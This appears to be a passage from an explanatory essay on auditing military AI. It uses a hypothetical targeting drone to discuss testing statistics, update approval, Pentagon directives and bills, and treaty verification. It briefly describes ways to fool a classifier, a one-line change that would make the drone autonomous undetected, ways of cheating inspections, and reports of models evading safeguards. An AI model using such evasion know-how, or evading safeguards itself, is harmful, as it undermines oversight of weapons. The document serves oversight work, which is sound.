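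The auditor also has to check that the proof is about the network the drone will run. Engineers often shrink a network for a small drone by storing each weight with far fewer digits. This produces a different network, so a proof about the original does not carry over. The supplier should prove properties of the version that technicians install, and testers should run that version on the drone's own chip.

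### What the weights and training data add

A tester without the weights can only try inputs and see what comes out. With the weights, the tester can also calculate which small change to an input would move the score most, make that change and repeat. In the two-input network, the formula 0.5 − 2x₂ shows that the score falls as the engine gets hotter. An enemy could therefore hide a vehicle by heating its engine, although the auditor had set out to check whether cooling it would work. At x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, the score is −0.1, so the network classifies the vehicle as civilian.

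The competition gives some idea of how much this helps. In a set of 1,080 checks on networks with 30 inputs, 662 of the statements were false. SuperSimple, a basic tool that uses the weights to guide its search, found counterexamples to all 662. SobolBox, which treats the network as a closed box, found counterexamples to 203 on the same type of computer. On the ACAS Xu networks, which have only five inputs, SobolBox did slightly better, with 42 counterexamples to SuperSimple's 38. The tools differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using the weights, but the results fit the expectation that blind search works with few inputs and works poorly with the thousands in an image.

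Access to the weights also lets auditors try to find out why a network gives an answer. One common method produces a heat map showing which parts of an image most affected the score. In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues used such maps and found that an image classifier recognised horses partly by a copyright tag in the corner of photographs. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled it a horse. A similar map might show that the drone's classifier relies on the road under a tank instead of the tank.

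These methods can mislead, however. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues reported that some popular kinds of heat map looked much the same after the researchers replaced the network's weights with random numbers, which means such maps can't be showing what the network learned.

By late 2026, researchers could often identify what individual parts of a network respond to and could translate some of its internal activity into text, but they could not fully explain how a large network arrives at its outputs. Fujimoto and Benz doubt these methods for that reason. They want evidence that AI experts everywhere would accept, which is a sensible standard for a treaty between rivals. A ministry's own auditors can use weaker evidence, because they can treat an explanation as a lead and test it. If a heat map suggests that the classifier relies on the road, they can run it on photographs of tanks in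 a field. Inspecting the weights can miss some deliberately planted behaviour, so a clean result does not prove that nobody has tampered with the network.

The training data is easier to understand than the network itself, and it may be more useful. An auditor can count how many images show each type of vehicle, terrain, season and camera angle. If only 40 of 200,000 images show tanks in snow, the auditor can predict that the network will probably struggle to recognize them in winter, without understanding how it works. The auditor can also look for accidental patterns, such as military vehicles that nearly always have their engines running.

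Auditors can also check whether the same images, or near-copies of them, appear in both the training and test data. If a developer films one lorry for a minute and divides the frames at random between training and testing, the network can score well by memorising that lorry.

Finally, the auditor should have people relabel a sample of images. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated that an average of at least 3.3 percent of the labels were wrong in the test sets of ten widely used datasets. A perfect classifier would appear to make mistakes about 3 percent of the time on such a test set, so the auditor couldn't use the set to confirm that the drone mislabels fewer than 2 percent of civilian vehicles.

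### How many tests are enough

Since proofs cover so little of what the classifier does, most of the evidence about it has to come from tests. A simple rule shows how much a clean test record is worth. Suppose the classifier fails in a fraction p of cases. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the failure rate at which such a lucky run would have only a 5 percent chance:

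(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/n.

| Independent trials with no failures | Failure rate that the record supports |
|---|---|
| 30 | Below 10 percent |
| 300 | Below 1 percent |
| 3,000 | Below 0.1 percent |
| 3,000,000 | Below one in a million |

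A supplier who reports 300 perfect trials has shown only that the failure rate is probably below 1 percent. If the drones observe 5,000 civilian vehicles a day, a 1 percent failure rate would mean 50 mistakes a day. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise that upper bound to about 1.6 percent.

Demanding a perfect record can reject a classifier that meets the standard. Suppose the standard allows the classifier to label at most 2 percent of civilian vehicles as military. By the rule, 150 trials without a mistake would be enough. But a classifier with a true error rate of 1.1 percent, which meets the standard comfortably, would do this only about 19 percent of the time. A larger test that allows some mistakes is fairer. If the classifier makes 11 mistakes in 1,000 trials, the upper bound on its error rate is about 1.8 percent, so it passes.

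The trials have to be independent. Three hundred pictures of 30 vehicles, ten of each, are closer to 30 trials than to 300, because a network that gets one picture of a van wrong will probably get other pictures of that van wrong too. The bound would then be nearer 10 percent than 1 percent.

Even an accurate error rate can mislead testers about how many of the vehicles labelled military will actually be civilian. Suppose the classifier recognises 95 percent of military vehicles and mislabels 1 percent of civilian ones as military, and 1 vehicle in 100 is military. Out of 10,000 vehicles, it correctly labels 95 of the 100 military ones but also labels 99 of the 9,900 civilian ones as military. More than half of the vehicles that operators see labelled as military are then civilian. A test on equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles would hide this problem, so testers need to report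 both error rates and estimate what proportion of vehicles will be military where the drone will fly.

### The Air Force targeting model

The 3/n rule applies only to the conditions that the testers sampled, and a system can perform much worse outside them. In December 2021, Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported an example from Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer. An experimental target-recognition program performed well when its sensor viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was now accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", as quoted in Slashdot's *An Experimental Target-Recognition AI Mistakenly Thought It Was Succeeding*.

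The 90 percent in the headline was the program's own estimate. Many classifiers attach a confidence score to each label, but the same network computes both. If the training data contained no views from above, nothing in the training would have made the scores accurate for those views. An operator who saw "90 percent" beside each target would have had no warning that the labels were unreliable. Testers should therefore check the scores as well as the labels. In every condition where the drone will fly, about nine in ten of the labels scored at 90 percent should be right.

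The published account does not give the number of images. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so readers can't tell which change lowered performance. Simpson's figure of 25 percent was also rough. But the gap is so large that these uncertainties hardly affect the lesson.

The problem would also have been easy to discover. A program that is right 90 percent of the time has about a 1 in 110,000 chance of getting three or fewer out of ten independent images right. At 25 percent accuracy, two or three out of ten is the most likely result. Testing ten images from the second sensor would probably have exposed the problem, whereas testing 10,000 more from the first would not. An auditor could have predicted it without running the program, by listing the angles in the training data.

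### Choosing the conditions

Testing every combination of conditions is impractical. Five kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather, day and night, and four camera angles make 5 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 120 combinations. To support a failure rate below 1 percent in each, testers would need 300 independent trials per combination without a failure, or 36,000 in total. Simmons-Edler and colleagues complain that existing certification procedures, designed for conventional systems, offer little guidance on what to measure for AI. Testers can at least begin with a few dozen trials in the conditions that differ most from the training data, and run larger samples in the conditions where the drone will fly most often.

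Simulated images are cheaper, and they let testers change one thing at a time, which the Air Force's comparison did not do. But a simulator also has gaps, so before relying on it, testers should photograph some of the same scenes and check that the classifier makes similar mistakes on the real and simulated images.

An enemy will look for conditions in which the classifier fails. If it fails on one vehicle in 10,000, an opponent who learns what that vehicle looks like can make all its own vehicles look the same. The 3/n rule assumes random sampling, so it does not cover this case, however large n is. A ministry therefore also needs a team that looks for failures, with access to the model's weights and a supply of paint, netting and heaters to change how vehicles appear. As with attacks on software, an unsuccessful search shows only that this team found no failure in the time it had.

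Tests should include the operators as well, because testing the network alone can't show how many of its mistakes they will catch. Suppose the classifier mislabels 1 percent of civilian vehicles. If operators catch four out of five of these mistakes, the drone and its crew together get 0.2 percent wrong. If they have come to trust the labels and catch only one in ten, the figure is 0.9 percent.

Once testers know where the classifier works, ordinary code can help to keep it there. The drone could hide the label whenever the camera angle or the light is outside the tested range:

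`show_label = angle_tested AND light_tested`

A reviewer can read this line, and an engineer can prove that no label reaches the operator unless the camera angle and the light are both within the tested range. The check works only for conditions that the drone can measure. A model of civilian lorry that goes on sale after the tests can still pass it, and the operator will then see whatever label the network gives.

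## Keeping an approval valid after updates

A test record or a proof applies to one version of a system, used in the conditions that the auditors considered. Suppliers of military AI may send updates every week, which is too often for a ministry to repeat the whole audit each time. If the ministry accepted every update without checking it, it would soon be flying drones with unaudited software. It therefore needs a way to work out which findings each update has made out of date.

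### Why approvals expire

New code is the most obvious reason an approval can stop being valid. Even a security patch can do damage, as one from Huawei did when it switched off a product's backup protections. Retraining the hypothetical drone's classifier doesn't change the code, but it makes every test of the old weights out of date. A new configuration file can move the permitted area.

An approval can also expire while the software stays the same, as the Patriot's effectively did when the Army began running it for days at a time. The same is true when a classifier that passed its tests in European forests is sent to a desert. Conditions can also change gradually while a drone stays in the same region, for instance as the enemy buys new lorries. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call the loss of performance over time "drift", and warn that models advising commanders may drift in ways that operators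 cannot detect.

With a hosted model, such as the drone's remote route planner, the supplier can replace the product without the ministry installing anything. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou put the same questions to two versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI had released three months apart. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 percent with the March version to 51 percent with the June version. A customer whose software requested "GPT-4" without specifying a version would have moved from one to the other automatically.

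### Recording the approved version and classifying changes

The ministry first has to record exactly what it approved. The record should contain hashes of the source code, binary, weights and configuration files, along with the build tools and the test results. It should also list the conditions the ministry approved the system for, such as terrain, season, camera angle, hours of continuous running and crew training. If the Patriot's users had kept such a list, they could have seen that running a battery for four days was outside its approval.

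The ministry can't hash a route planner that runs on someone else's servers, but the contract can require the supplier to keep the approved version available and to announce any replacement a month ahead. Engineers can also send the planner the same 200 route requests every night and compare the answers with stored ones. Different answers suggest a change, although some models vary their answers anyway. Identical answers are weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because a change might affect only other routes.

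Each change then needs a class, which determines the checks to repeat. The class should depend mainly on which findings relied on the altered part and whether the drone will still operate in the recorded conditions. Length is a poor guide, since adding `OR test_mode` to the release logic takes only a few characters but could let test mode bypass the other release conditions. Even a new camera driver, which contains no targeting code, may invalidate the classifier's test results if it makes the images brighter.

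A workable scheme for the drone might have four classes:

| Class | Example | Who approves it | Checks before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | A corrected spelling on the operator's screen | The programme's engineers | Rebuild the program, match the binary and run the automated tests |
| Limited | A new version of the radio library | An independent auditor | The routine checks, plus a review of the new code and everything that depends on it |
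| Major | New weights or a new release rule | The official who approved the drone | The routine checks, plus new tests or proofs for that component and a legal review |
| New use | The same drone in a new climate | The same official, with legal advice | Tests in the new conditions |

The supplier shouldn't decide which updates count as routine, because it saves money on each one that does. Many small changes can also add up to a different system, so the ministry should repeat the full audit at a fixed interval, perhaps every year.

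Medical regulators speed up the approval of updates by reviewing planned changes in advance. Under a law Congress passed in 2022, the maker of a medical device can describe the changes it expects to make and the tests it will run on each. If the Food and Drug Administration approves the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. A drone contract could include a similar plan for monthly retraining, with the test conditions and pass marks set in advance, though it would not cover unforeseen changes.

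The last step is to log how the drone behaves in service, including which version each aircraft runs. Suppose the classifier labelled 3 percent of vehicles as military in autumn and 9 percent in January. There may be more military vehicles on the roads, or the classifier may be mistaking warm engines in cold air for tanks. People can't tell which from the log alone, because it doesn't record which labels were wrong. They have to check a random sample of the images, including images of vehicles that the drone labelled civilian.

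### Three changes to the drone

Suppose planners send the drones a new map file that extends the permitted area. The proof of the release logic still holds, because it takes the value of `inside` as given, but it doesn't cover errors in the file. If someone types the eastern edge as longitude 36.21 instead of 36.12, then at 48 degrees north the drones can release their weapons in a strip 6.7 kilometres wide that nobody meant to include. A second person should compare the old and new boundaries on a map, and engineers should test points just inside and outside the new line.

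They should also load the file on one drone before sending it to the fleet. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a data file that called for 21 input values, but the installed program supplied only 20. The program read memory it should not have, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. Customers could delay new versions of the program, but not these files. A ministry that exempts data from its checks would make the same mistake.

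If the new area includes a desert where nobody has tested the classifier, the map file also counts as a new use. An engineer who looked only at the file would probably miss this, so the record needs to list terrain.

If the supplier retrains the classifier on more images, all the earlier test results and any proofs about the network become invalid. The review of the navigation code and the proof of the release logic remain valid as long as the rest of the program stays the same. Testers should run the new weights on the drone's own chip in every approved condition, using some images the supplier has never seen, and check that the confidence scores and the threshold still make sense.

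An updated network can make fewer mistakes overall and still make new ones. Out of 1,000 civilian vehicles, the old network might mislabel 11 and the new one 8. If six of those eight are ambulances that the old network labeled correctly, operators who have learned to trust the drone about ambulances are worse off. In 2019 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that an update that makes an AI more accurate can make the person and the AI perform worse together, because the person's sense of when to trust the AI is out of date. Testers should therefore compare how the two networks label each vehicle and tell crews what has changed.

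The third update changes the release logic. Suppose the supplier makes each authorisation expire after ten minutes, because the specification allowed one given on Monday to permit a release on Thursday. This may take only three lines of code, but it adds a fifth event, expiry, to the four in the old proof. If the programmer repeats the cancellation bug, and expiry clears `auth` but leaves the drone armed, an expired authorisation will still permit a release. Engineers have to add expiry to the model and the time limit to the specification, then run the proof again. With this bug, the proof would fail at the expiry event.

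Auditors must also match the new binary to its source, and officials must decide whether ten minutes is right when the enemy may be jamming the radio. The classifier's test results remain valid after this update if its weights and the code that runs it stay the same.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main rule is Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, last revised in January 2023. After a weapon's initial operational testing, engineers must check that any further change has not weakened critical safety features. They must run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to see whether a change has broken something. These tests must identify new operating states and new ways of moving between them. The expiring authorisation is that sort of change, so the directive is quite demanding on this point.

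The directive is much vaguer about when senior officials must review a weapon again. Autonomous weapons generally need these officials' approval before formal development and again before fielding. A variant of an approved weapon needs a new review only if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ "substantially" from those of the original. The list sensibly covers changes of use as well as changes of software, but the directive does not define a substantial difference. A programme office could argue that a retrained classifier has the same algorithm because its code is unchanged, while an auditor could reply that every weight is different. Measurable triggers would be better, for example any update that changes more than 0.5 percent of the labels the classifier assigns to a stored set of images, or any use on terrain missing from the approval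 record.

The hypothetical drone would probably avoid this senior review because an operator authorises each attack. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Section 1061 of the 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it waives the review. This requirement does little to close the gap in the definition, because an office that considers a change insubstantial doesn't need a waiver.

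### The proposals in Congress

In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed giving the Pentagon a year to revise the directive, in Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The revised policy would also cover AI that plans operations or recommends targets, and would have to include "appropriate requirements for auditability", periodic reviews of approved systems, and safeguards for systems in temporary use. Twice a year until the end of 2032, the Pentagon would tell Congress which systems it had approved, restricted or suspended.

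In its summary, the subcommittee promises rules for "rapid revalidation", but the bill calls for procedures for "rapidly fielding capabilities following material changes to software, models, data, or operational context". Officials could meet that requirement by shortening the checks. The bill also leaves "material" and "auditability" undefined, so it would leave the Pentagon to resolve the directive's main problem.

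Another section of the House draft would create a registry of the version history, performance and security status of AI systems on platforms that serve several parts of the department. The goal is to deploy new models on these platforms within 30 days of their public release. The registry would help an auditor of a shared route planner, but it would exclude platforms built for a single weapon.

The Senate committee's version would write the directive's review process into law and set testing criteria, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Weapons would have to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, which investigators would need if an update went wrong. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to ensure that systems work against enemies who adapt. But the Pentagon's budget request would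 cut that office's funding by two thirds, so it is unclear who would do the extra testing.

Both chambers also wanted a central record of AI failures. Under the House proposal, staff would report exploitable weaknesses and any incident in which an AI system caused unintended harm, operated outside its approved limits, performed materially worse in realistic conditions, or could foreseeably have caused significant harm. An official would decide whether each report needed a local, programme-level or department-wide response. For a department-wide problem, the Pentagon would have to confirm that any fixes were in place before it continued to use the system. If one unit's retrained classifier began to mislabel ambulances, every other unit using the same weights could find out.

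Wiley Rein's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD* (2026), an analysis by a law firm that advises contractors, criticises the bill's definitions as extremely broad. It also points out that the bill protects a company from penalties only "on the basis of that report alone", so officials could still act on other evidence. Contractors might then hesitate to show the government unfinished models. The concern is reasonable, but a narrow definition would exclude near misses, which can warn a ministry of a problem before it causes harm.

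The bill that negotiators released on December 8, 2026 shows only some of this work. The Senate Armed Services Committee says the bill came from its own June version and the one the House passed on July 22. The House of Representatives text has a section on modernising weapon platforms and protecting them from cyberattack. The House draft under the same title would have added at least three weapon platforms to a trial of near real-time monitoring. Other sections cover a directory of test sites, a faster route through testing for certain programmes, and a pilot of automated tools that protect AI systems' data.

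Those sections could make it easier to test and monitor an updated weapon, but they don't set a rule for when to repeat an approval. The House had put its revision of Directive 3000.09 and its incident programme in a later part of the bill, on cyberspace. Their inclusion in the committee's draft does not show that negotiators kept them. Programme offices should work from the 2023 directive until a signed law changes it.

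### Updates written by AI

AI tools let suppliers write updates faster. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that a Pentagon instruction on using these tools took effect on September 8. Under the instruction, AI-generated code is "unverified input" and must go through the same reviews and security tests as code that people write. A person must approve any AI-generated change to a function critical to safety or security, and the developers remain accountable for the result.

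Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. If auditors discovered that a certain model routinely left out a length check, they could use these records to find all the other code it had generated. Developers may not put non-public defence code into AI services that the Pentagon has not approved. An auditor using an AI tool to review the drone's code would presumably face the same restriction.

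Human approval is the weakest part, because if an AI agent changes 2,000 lines a day, a person reading 300 lines an hour needs almost seven hours to keep up and will be tempted to skim. The rule is realistic only if the safety-critical code is small and separate from the rest, as the drone's release logic is. The instruction also requires offices to keep monitoring how AI systems perform in operation, which could catch a failing classifier that code review would miss.

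### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, have proposed a bill that would make large AI suppliers report on themselves. The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would give the secretary of defense 180 days to issue reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some other conditions (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

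These companies would have to disclose:

- their policies, practices and security measures for their models;
- who has access to the weights and to training;
- suspected incidents that materially affect the technology's security, integrity or availability;
- unauthorised access to data or models, theft and sabotage;
- past cases in which a model evaded safeguards, acted without a prompt or otherwise behaved in a worrying way.

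Each company would certify at least every 90 days that its information was still accurate and complete. It would report national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovering them. It would report a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model within seven days of discovering that the issue was material.

That last deadline could fall months after the company first sees a problem. If its engineers saw a model ignore an instruction in March but didn't conclude until June that this was material, the seven days would begin in June. A supplier that updates its model every week would also release about a dozen versions between certifications.

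The threshold works better for developers of the largest models than for weapons makers. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four of these developers, which would qualify if officials count the maximum value. But a contract for 200 of the hypothetical drones at $80,000 each would be worth $16 million, so the drone maker would owe no reports unless it had larger AI contracts.

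### Reports or access to the repository

A ministry could instead watch the supplier's code directly. Its auditors would have read-only access to the repository and receive an alert whenever a programmer altered a sensitive file. The contract would have to grant this access, since the Senate's data-rights proposal for the 2027 act covers only what a supplier delivers. The two methods would catch different things:

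| Event | Banks–Gillibrand report | Repository monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the weights | Within 72 hours, once the supplier notices | Only if auditors also see the access records |
| A programmer weakens the release rule | Only if the supplier recognises a material problem | Possibly the same day |
| An attacker alters the program during the build | Only if the supplier notices | Not unless auditors repeat the build |
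| A model evades safeguards in the supplier's own tests | Within seven days, once the supplier considers it material | Probably not |
| The classifier fails in winter | Only if the supplier hears of it and considers it material | No |

Reports require little work from the government, but they depend on the supplier noticing a problem and admitting it. Monitoring takes more work. Suppose the drone's programmers make 400 changes a month and an auditor spends 20 minutes on each. These fairly shallow reviews would take 133 hours, most of one person's working month. If only 20 of the changes touch the release logic, position code, message handling or updater, the auditor could spend two hours on each of those and finish in 40 hours. Automated tools could scan the rest. Monitoring would also require the supplier to expose unfinished work, and some programmers would dislike having an outsider watch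 them.

Access to source code does not guarantee that auditors will find a back door. Over more than two years, someone using the name Jia Tan gained the trust of the volunteers behind XZ Utils, a free compression program whose repository anyone could read, and then planted a back door. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it in March 2024 because logins on his test computer were taking about half a second too long. Part of the attack existed only in the packages prepared for release, so auditors who monitored the repository without rebuilding the released program would have missed that part.

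For the drone, it is better to monitor the few files that can lead to a weapon release and to have every version built independently. A reporting duty is better for the classifier and the hosted planner, because the code would show little trace of stolen weights or strange behaviour in the supplier's laboratory. The ministry should apply that duty to any supplier whose software can affect an attack, whatever the value of the contract.

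## Inspecting code between rival states

A ministry and its supplier both want the drone to work, so when an auditor finds a flaw, somebody repairs it. An inspector from a rival state may report the same flaw to a government that would rather exploit it. That government could use the weights of the hypothetical drone's classifier to work out how to hide its tanks, and the radio code to look for a way to take over the aircraft. The drone's owner can't avoid this by choosing reviewers it trusts, because the inspection is meant to convince people who don't trust the owner. A buyer can also withhold payment until missing files arrive, while a state that suspects a rival of hiding something has only diplomacy, sanctions and its own spies.

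Rivals usually want to check something narrower than a buyer does. Many governments want to ban or restrict autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, while still allowing remotely controlled ones. The two can be physically identical. A programmer could make the invented drone autonomous by letting its classifier's label stand in for an operator's authorisation:

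`release = (authorised OR labelled_military) AND inside_area`

The drone would then attack anything in the permitted area that its classifier labeled as a military vehicle, and nobody could see the difference from outside.

### Altmann's objection to code inspection

*Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) gives two reasons why inspecting the software would not solve this problem. Armed forces would consider it much too intrusive, and even if inspectors found nothing wrong, the owner could quickly upload a version that attacks autonomously. Altmann, a German physicist who has studied disarmament since 1985, would prefer to ban all armed uncrewed vehicles, because inspectors could check for bomb bays and weapon mounts by eye. But about 40 countries already own armed drones and will not give them up soon.

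The second reason is stronger. A ministry can use reproducible builds and signed binaries to confirm what its own drones run, and repeat the check every morning. Foreign inspectors might visit twice a year and would probably lose access when a war began, when the owner would have the most reason to change the software.

### Sealed records of each attack

Altmann's alternative is to check afterwards whether a person controlled each attack. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, first set out the method for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want to ban autonomous weapons. It would work roughly as follows:

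1. The operator's console records the video and data that the operator saw, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands. It also records codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander, which they might carry in physical keys that the weapon needs in order to work.
2. When the operator orders the attack, a device on the console computes a hash of this record and stores it with the time. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its design is public.
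3. Immediately after the attack, the console sends the hash and time to the weapon. A second glass box there stores them, along with the time of firing and a hash of the weapon's own data.
4. Inspectors from an international treaty organisation periodically collect the hashes and times. The state keeps the records themselves.
5. If the organisation later asks about an attack, the state hands over the record. The inspectors compute its hash and compare it with the one they hold.

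Suppose the drone released its weapon at 14:03:09. A console time of 14:03:07 is consistent with a human command, but 14:03:12 would mean the order came after the release. If someone later changed one pixel of the video, the hashes would no longer match.

Altmann expects the organisation to wait some months, though probably not much more than a year, until the details can no longer affect the fighting. It could choose attacks at random or follow up suspicious ones. If 1 percent of 10,000 attacks were autonomous, a random sample of 100 would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 a 95 percent chance.

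A match proves that the record existed at the time of the attack and that nobody has altered it since. The two glass boxes also show that a command left the console before the weapon fired and that the console and weapon were in contact. The method hides the video, the target and the software. According to Gubrud and Altmann, someone who stole the organisation's database would get only "strings of gibberish", but that is slightly too optimistic, because the times alone would show how often and on which days a state attacked.

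Short records are also easier to guess than video. If each record contained only the weapon's position, to the nearest 10 metres, in an area 100 kilometres square, there would be 100 million possibilities. An ordinary laptop could hash them all in about a minute and find the match. Engineers can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it.

The most serious weakness is that a hash can show that a record is unchanged, but not that it was true when it was made. A state could program the console to issue the commands itself while a soldier sat with both hands on the controls. Or the soldier could press the button himself, but do so every two seconds for whatever target the computer proposed. Gubrud and Altmann would forbid this by requiring the commander to have enough information to judge the target without relying on machine recognition. The invented drone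 would fail that test if its operators relied on the classifier's labels. Inspectors could at least see from the video how long an operator looked at each target.

Weapons that nobody registered would have no glass box, so other evidence would have to reveal their attacks. Jamming can also stop the console from sending its hash to the weapon, by cutting the link after an operator has chosen a target. That is when armed forces are most tempted to let the drone finish the attack alone. Altmann suggests that weapons that destroy themselves in the attack send their data to the control station first, but that also requires a working link. He acknowledges that the rules for such weapons, and the possible ways of cheating, still need study. This gap is large because many of the drones used in Ukraine are built to crash into their targets.

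Sealed records also reveal a violation only after an attack. A state could secretly prepare autonomous software and install it on the first day of a war. Gubrud and Altmann argued in 2013 that powerful autonomous weapons need extensive testing, which would be hard to conceal. Their argument is less convincing now because developers can do much of the work in simulation or on video from remotely controlled flights.

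### Evidence from the battlefield

In March 2021 a United Nations report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone this way but acknowledged that Turkish systems could have the technology. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, uses the case to introduce a search for physical clues.

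Sensors might show that a drone reacted faster than a person could. If hundreds of drones change course together in response to events, they are unlikely to each have a pilot. Investigators can also recover flight logs and parts from wreckage, and a drone that had no way to receive commands probably chose its own target or followed a programmed route. Most of these clues have innocent explanations, and military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, so this evidence is more useful for deciding which sealed records to request than for proving a violation.

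### Inspecting only the parts that matter

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, proposes dividing a weapon's software into two kinds of zone to make inspection before a war more acceptable. Inspectors may examine the "verification zones", which contain the functions that AI must not control. They stay out of the "quarantine zones" and assume that everything in them could be AI.

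On the hypothetical drone, the release logic would be in a verification zone, while the classifier and the fuel management software would be in quarantine. Inspectors would read the release logic and trace the source of each command it accepts. A small program called a checkpoint would pass only agreed types of message between the zones. It might accept target coordinates from a quarantined program but block an order to fire.

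Such an inspection can show that quarantined AI has no permitted route to the release command, without revealing the weights or the sensors. Mittelsteadt advises states to keep secret technology out of the verification zone. This is feasible for the drone, because its release logic gives an enemy little help as long as authorisation depends on a secret key. In many existing weapons, the secret technology is not so easily separated from the code to be inspected, and their makers would have to redesign them.

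Mittelsteadt expects states to keep the operating system closed, which leaves a gap in the proposal. An ordinary operating system can change the memory of every program it runs, so a hidden function in it could set `authorised` to true without sending anything through the checkpoint. To prevent this, the release logic would need to run on its own computer, physically separated from the rest, or on a kernel such as seL4 whose code and proofs both sides could check.

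A quarantined program could also switch targets after an operator authorises an attack, for example by sending the coordinates of a different vehicle instead of the tank the operator chose. To prevent this, the authorisation should include the target's coordinates, and the release logic should reject any others. The inspected zone also has to include the console, because the drone cannot distinguish a valid authorisation sent by a person from one sent by a program on the ground.

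Mittelsteadt adds four further checks. The first could replace a software inspection, and the others look for changes after one:

| Check | What it can show | What it hides | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for AI chips | Whether a subsystem has hardware designed for neural networks | All the software | Ordinary processors can run small networks, and an AI chip may have a harmless use |
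| Keep a hash of the code | Whether the code has changed | The code | An altered drone may report the old hash, and legitimate updates also change it |
| Keep a scrambled copy of the code | Whether the code has changed | How the program works, unless someone unscrambles it | A rival can search the working copy for weaknesses |
| Monitor the computer's electromagnetic emissions | Whether the computer is running unfamiliar code | Most details of the code | Wear, power lines and jamming may change the emissions too |

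Kallenborn considers the absence of an AI chip strong evidence that a weapon is not autonomous. That seems wrong for small drones, as Mittelsteadt recognises. If a compact image network needs 300 million multiplications per picture, an ordinary processor that performs 10 billion a second could classify about 33 pictures a second, which is enough to follow a lorry.

A security chip could stop a drone from reporting an old hash, if both states trusted the chip. Scrambling is less promising. Mittelsteadt reports a DARPA estimate that defeating the best methods of the time took only about a day's work.

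The emissions monitor has the most impressive supporting result. In DARPA-funded research, a similar system detected more than 99 percent of malicious programs. Mittelsteadt concludes that such a monitor could detect violations "beyond a reasonable doubt", but a detection rate doesn't measure false alarms. If a monitor checked each of 200 drones every hour and raised a false alarm once in 1,000 checks, inspectors would get about five false alarms a day. An owner might also refuse to let a rival attach a device to its weapons, since the device could reveal their location.

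### What nuclear inspectors are allowed to see

Nuclear inspectors have had to check weapons whose designs were secret. Under the 1987 missile treaty, for instance, they could use neutron detectors to distinguish the three warheads of a banned SS-20 from the single warhead of a permitted SS-25 without opening the missile.

More sensitive measurements could reveal a warhead's design, so engineers developed the information barrier, a shielded instrument that shows inspectors only whether an item passes. If two states agree that a container must hold at least 2 kilograms of plutonium and the instrument measures 4.3, it turns on a green light without showing the inspectors that figure. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such instruments from 1996 to 2002, in a project that Altmann recommends as a model for testing sealed records.

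The owner fears that the instrument will leak the measurement, and the inspectors fear that the owner has rigged it. One remedy is to build several copies and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to check nuclear warheads without hiding the readings from inspectors. The inspectors surround a warhead with neutron detectors, each of which the owner has secretly given a starting count. Suppose a genuine warhead adds 640 at one position and 220 at another. The owner starts those detectors at 360 and 780, so both finish at 1,000. The inspectors see 1,000 on every detector and learn nothing about the design, whereas a fake would produce different totals.

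The owner could cheat by choosing starting counts for the detectors that suit a fake warhead. To prevent this, the owner prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspectors randomly assign one to the disputed warhead and the other to a warhead they already accept as genuine. A cheating owner would go undetected half the time in one round, but only once in 32 attempts after five rounds.

A zero-knowledge proof could show, without revealing a program's code, that the program with a certain hash never releases a weapon without a valid authorisation. Producing such a proof for a real weapon would be difficult, but the release logic is a good candidate because it is small and the rule it must follow is precise.

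After an inspection, software is harder to monitor than a warhead. Inspectors can seal a warhead's container, and its plutonium cannot be replaced remotely, but a drone's owner can replace its software by radio. Other states can also look for the reactors and processing plants needed to produce plutonium, whereas copying a program takes seconds and leaves nothing they could photograph.

An information barrier could also run a secret classifier on secret test images and show a green light if the classifier mislabelled fewer than 2 percent of civilian vehicles. The result would be useful but would cover only those images.

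### Shared research and the biological weapons precedent

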